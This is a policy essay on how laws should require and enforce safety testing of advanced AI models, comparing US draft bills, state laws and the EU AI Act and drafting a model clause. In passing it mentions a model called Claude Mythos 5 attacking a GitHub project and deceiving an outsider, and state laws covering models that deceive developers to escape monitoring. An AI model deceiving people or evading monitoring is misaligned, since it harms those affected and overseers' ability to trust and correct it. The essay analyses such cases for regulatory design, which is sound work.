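The draft federal act would rely on government-licensed private auditors. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could revoke an auditor's licence for using obsolete methods or lacking independence. This would give auditors a reason to keep up with the science even if Congress never revises the act. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which had less than $15 million in 2026.

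Each large developer would hire its own auditor for an audit within a year of the act's passage and every six months after that. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic would release two or three models between audits at its early 2026 pace. CAISI could order extra audits after an incident or a major change to a model. The auditors would have to report their methods and any limits on their work, so a reader could tell whether a model was unable to do a dangerous task or ran out of tokens.

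Cantwell's framework would use both government and third-party testers. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether models could help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. Participation under S. 3952 would be voluntary. If companies submitted models, information they called confidential would stay between them and the government's testers. That might encourage companies to cooperate, but legislators would have no right to see the results.

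### What follows from a bad, unclear or missing result

Many tests are inconclusive, so a rule also has to set who loses when the evidence is unclear. Under the AI Act, this depends on the stage. When a developer argues that a model above the computing threshold poses no systemic risk, unclear evidence counts against the developer, and the extra duties apply. But to keep a model off the market in an emergency, the Commission needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and that there is an urgent risk of serious damage.

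This difference makes sense, because extra testing is a much smaller burden than losing the right to sell a product. But the emergency power depends on an apparent breach of the law, and a dangerous discovery is not always a breach. A developer can test a model properly and report everything, and somebody can still find a way past its safeguards a few days later. A finding like Amazon's about Claude Fable 5 might therefore not have been enough to trigger the emergency power.

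The US Commerce Department restricted Fable without having to identify a breach. Its power was broader than the EU's, but Anthropic had less protection against a mistake. In the EU, a company facing a fine would have at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings and could see the documents cited in them, with confidential parts removed.

Under the American state laws and the draft federal act, developers mostly decide in advance how they will respond to a bad result. Regulators can fine a company that does not publish its plan or report an incident. Whether a fine changes a company's behaviour depends on the company's size. For one with $50 billion in yearly sales, $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. At the draft federal act's rate of $1 million a day, the fine for one continuing violation would take about four years to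 reach that amount.

A missing test result should not count as a pass. If it does, a developer that suspects its model is dangerous is better off not testing it. Legislators can prevent this by limiting who may use an untested model and fining its developer. The limits matter most for models with public weights, which nobody can withdraw after a bad result.

### Fixed terms and changing tests

A company that may be fined 3% of its yearly sales needs to know beforehand what the law requires. A judge needs something definite to apply, and two companies that behave the same way should be treated alike. Lawyers therefore like rules with numbers, deadlines and named documents. Testers have good reason to resist such rules, because a fixed test soon goes out of date. Legislators have tried to satisfy both sides in several ways.

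#### Delegation

Legislators can write the lasting parts of a rule into the statute and let another body revise the technical parts. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the computing threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are much quicker than a new law. The draft federal act would have CAISI recommend changes to key definitions every year from 2028, but a definition could still go out of date if nobody acted on the recommendations.

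#### Safe harbours

Under a safe harbour, a company that follows an approved method doesn't have to prove that the method is good enough. The EU's Code of Practice, developed by independent experts, works somewhat like this. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that sign it get "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025).

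Developers can also choose another adequate method and ask the Commission to assess it. This is useful to a company that has found a better test than the approved one. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but that did not exempt it from the Act.

A safe harbour can also protect a company that keeps using an approved testing method after the method goes out of date, which gives the company little reason to look further. Legislators can withdraw the protection from a company that knew its method would miss a danger.

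#### Incident reports

Incident reports can give regulators evidence even when no one has designed the right test, but their value depends on what counts as an incident. The AI Act's definition requires harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. The state laws also mostly require actual harm, although they cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

Claude Mythos 5's attack on a GitHub project might therefore not have counted as an incident under any of these laws. It caused no known harm, and the model deceived an outsider, not its developer. The draft federal act would be more likely to cover such a case because it does not require actual harm, but it leaves out the scenarios involving deception. Regulators would learn much more if the definition included attempts, because close calls are more common than disasters.

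New York's 72-hour reporting deadline gets a warning to officials sooner, while California's 15-day deadline gives a company more time to find out what happened. A law could require a short notice within 72 hours and a full account later.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes legislators revisit a rule. The draft federal act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but the block would end after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act are among the laws the act could displace. Testing before release could count as either developing a model or deploying it, so courts might have to decide which state testing rules survive.

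S. 3952 would end its testing programme after seven years. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, those tasks will be about 35 times longer in three years and 4,000 times longer in seven. Seven years is reasonable for an institution that needs to hire staff and build laboratories, but far too long for a particular test. A test should expire within about a year unless somebody has checked that it still works.

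### Rewriting the clause

A workable version of "Developers shall prove that the model is safe" has to be much longer. This invented clause assumes that the law defines a covered model by training compute, with exceptions in both directions:

> (1) Before releasing a covered model, or letting it act unsupervised on the internet or on the company's own systems, the developer must test whether the model can give substantial help with any harm listed in Schedule 1. (2) The developer must use the best methods reasonably available, allow the tools and computing time that a capable attacker could afford, and test the model with its safeguards on and off. (3) The developer must send the regulator every result, with the version tested, the test conditions, and the findings that would have changed its conclusion. (4) An assessor chosen by the regulator must have enough access to repeat the tests.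 (5) If the model reaches a danger level in Schedule 1, the developer must not release it until the assessor finds that its safeguards meet Schedule 2. If a result is missing or unclear, the developer may release the model only to users whom the regulator has approved, until a repeated test gives a clear result. (6) The developer must repeat the tests after any change likely to affect the results, and must report within 72 hours any event in which the model caused or attempted a listed harm. (7) A developer that follows the regulator's current testing guidance satisfies clause 2, unless it knew that the guidance would miss a danger. The guidance expires after 12 months unless the regulator renews it.

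Each part of the original sentence caused a different problem:

| Original | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "Developers" | Covers a student's small model as well as the largest companies | The rule applies only to covered models |
| "shall prove" | Tests cannot prove that a danger is absent | The developer has to test well and report everything (paragraphs 2 and 3) |
| "the model" | The result depends on the version, tools and safeguards | The developer tests with safeguards on and off and reports the version (2 and 3) |
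| "is" | A result may not hold after an update | The developer repeats the tests after changes, and old guidance expires (6 and 7) |
| "safe" | Nobody can test for every possible harm | The law lists the harms and the danger levels (1 and 5) |
| No outside check | The developer judges its own product | An assessor can repeat the tests (4) |
| No consequences | Nobody knows what happens after a bad or missing result | The law limits release in each case (5) |

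The new clause still requires judgement. People will disagree about what counts as "substantial help" and how much a capable attacker can afford, so the regulator's guidance would have to give examples. The legislature should write Schedule 1 itself, or at least vote on it, because deciding which harms matter and how much risk to accept is a political choice.

The second sentence of paragraph 5 is also a political choice. It counts an unclear result against the developer, which is close to Miotti and Wasil's proposal that developers should provide positive evidence of safety. A legislature that wanted clear evidence of danger before restricting a model, as in Righetti's proposal, could change only this sentence, so that developers may release a model after an unclear result but not when a result is missing.

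The clause could delay releases, because assessors may be scarce. A small developer could wait weeks for one while a larger competitor went ahead. The regulator could shorten the wait by setting a deadline for the assessor, but it would then have to decide whether a developer may release its model if the assessor is late.

### Objections to this approach

Critics of delegation say it gives power to people nobody elected. Companies help write technical standards, and they often have more staff for the work than consumer groups do. A law can limit experts' power, as the EU's does by having a scientific panel advise while the Commission decides. The panel has up to 60 independent members, who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model by majority vote. They can also ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer, but the office may refuse, according to Future of Life Institute's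 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

That does not fully answer the critics, because most legislators can't tell whether a technical change is also a political one. Lowering a danger level from "can complete the attack" to "can complete most of it" could keep a product off the market, even though it may look like a detail. A legislature can require the body that makes such a change to explain it in plain language and give members time to reject it.

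A flexible duty can also be too vague to enforce. A developer may not know whether its methods reflect the state of the art, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. Courts manage with similar terms in other areas of law. A doctor, for example, has to meet the standard of a competent doctor, and courts hear from other doctors about what that means. AI testing has a much shorter history, and if every company tests badly, bad testing may become the accepted standard.

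Regulators could avoid this by treating the best practice of any leading developer as the minimum for all of them. This seems achievable, because each company could have filled many of the gaps in its spring 2025 reports by copying the others. But it might discourage companies from being the first to improve.

Once a test has legal consequences, developers have a reason to train models to pass it. Letting an assessor choose tests the developer has not seen would help but would not remove the incentive. The incentive is weaker when a good score does not end the developer's duties. Under the rewritten clause, a developer that passed every test would still have to report incidents and test again after an update.

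Some critics think testing takes attention away from better tools, especially liability, the duty to pay for harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent harms that no regulator thought to test for. But liability works poorly when the harm costs more than the company could pay, or when victims cannot show what caused it. Test records can help with the second problem, because they may show what a company knew before it released a model.

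Testing rules can weaken liability if companies cite a passed test as a defence in court. The draft federal act would keep existing common-law remedies, but it would protect licensed auditors from claims over losses caused by models they audited. This protection may persuade more firms to become auditors but also give them less reason to be careful. Legislators who want liability and testing to support each other can state in the law that passing a test does not by itself show that a developer took reasonable care.
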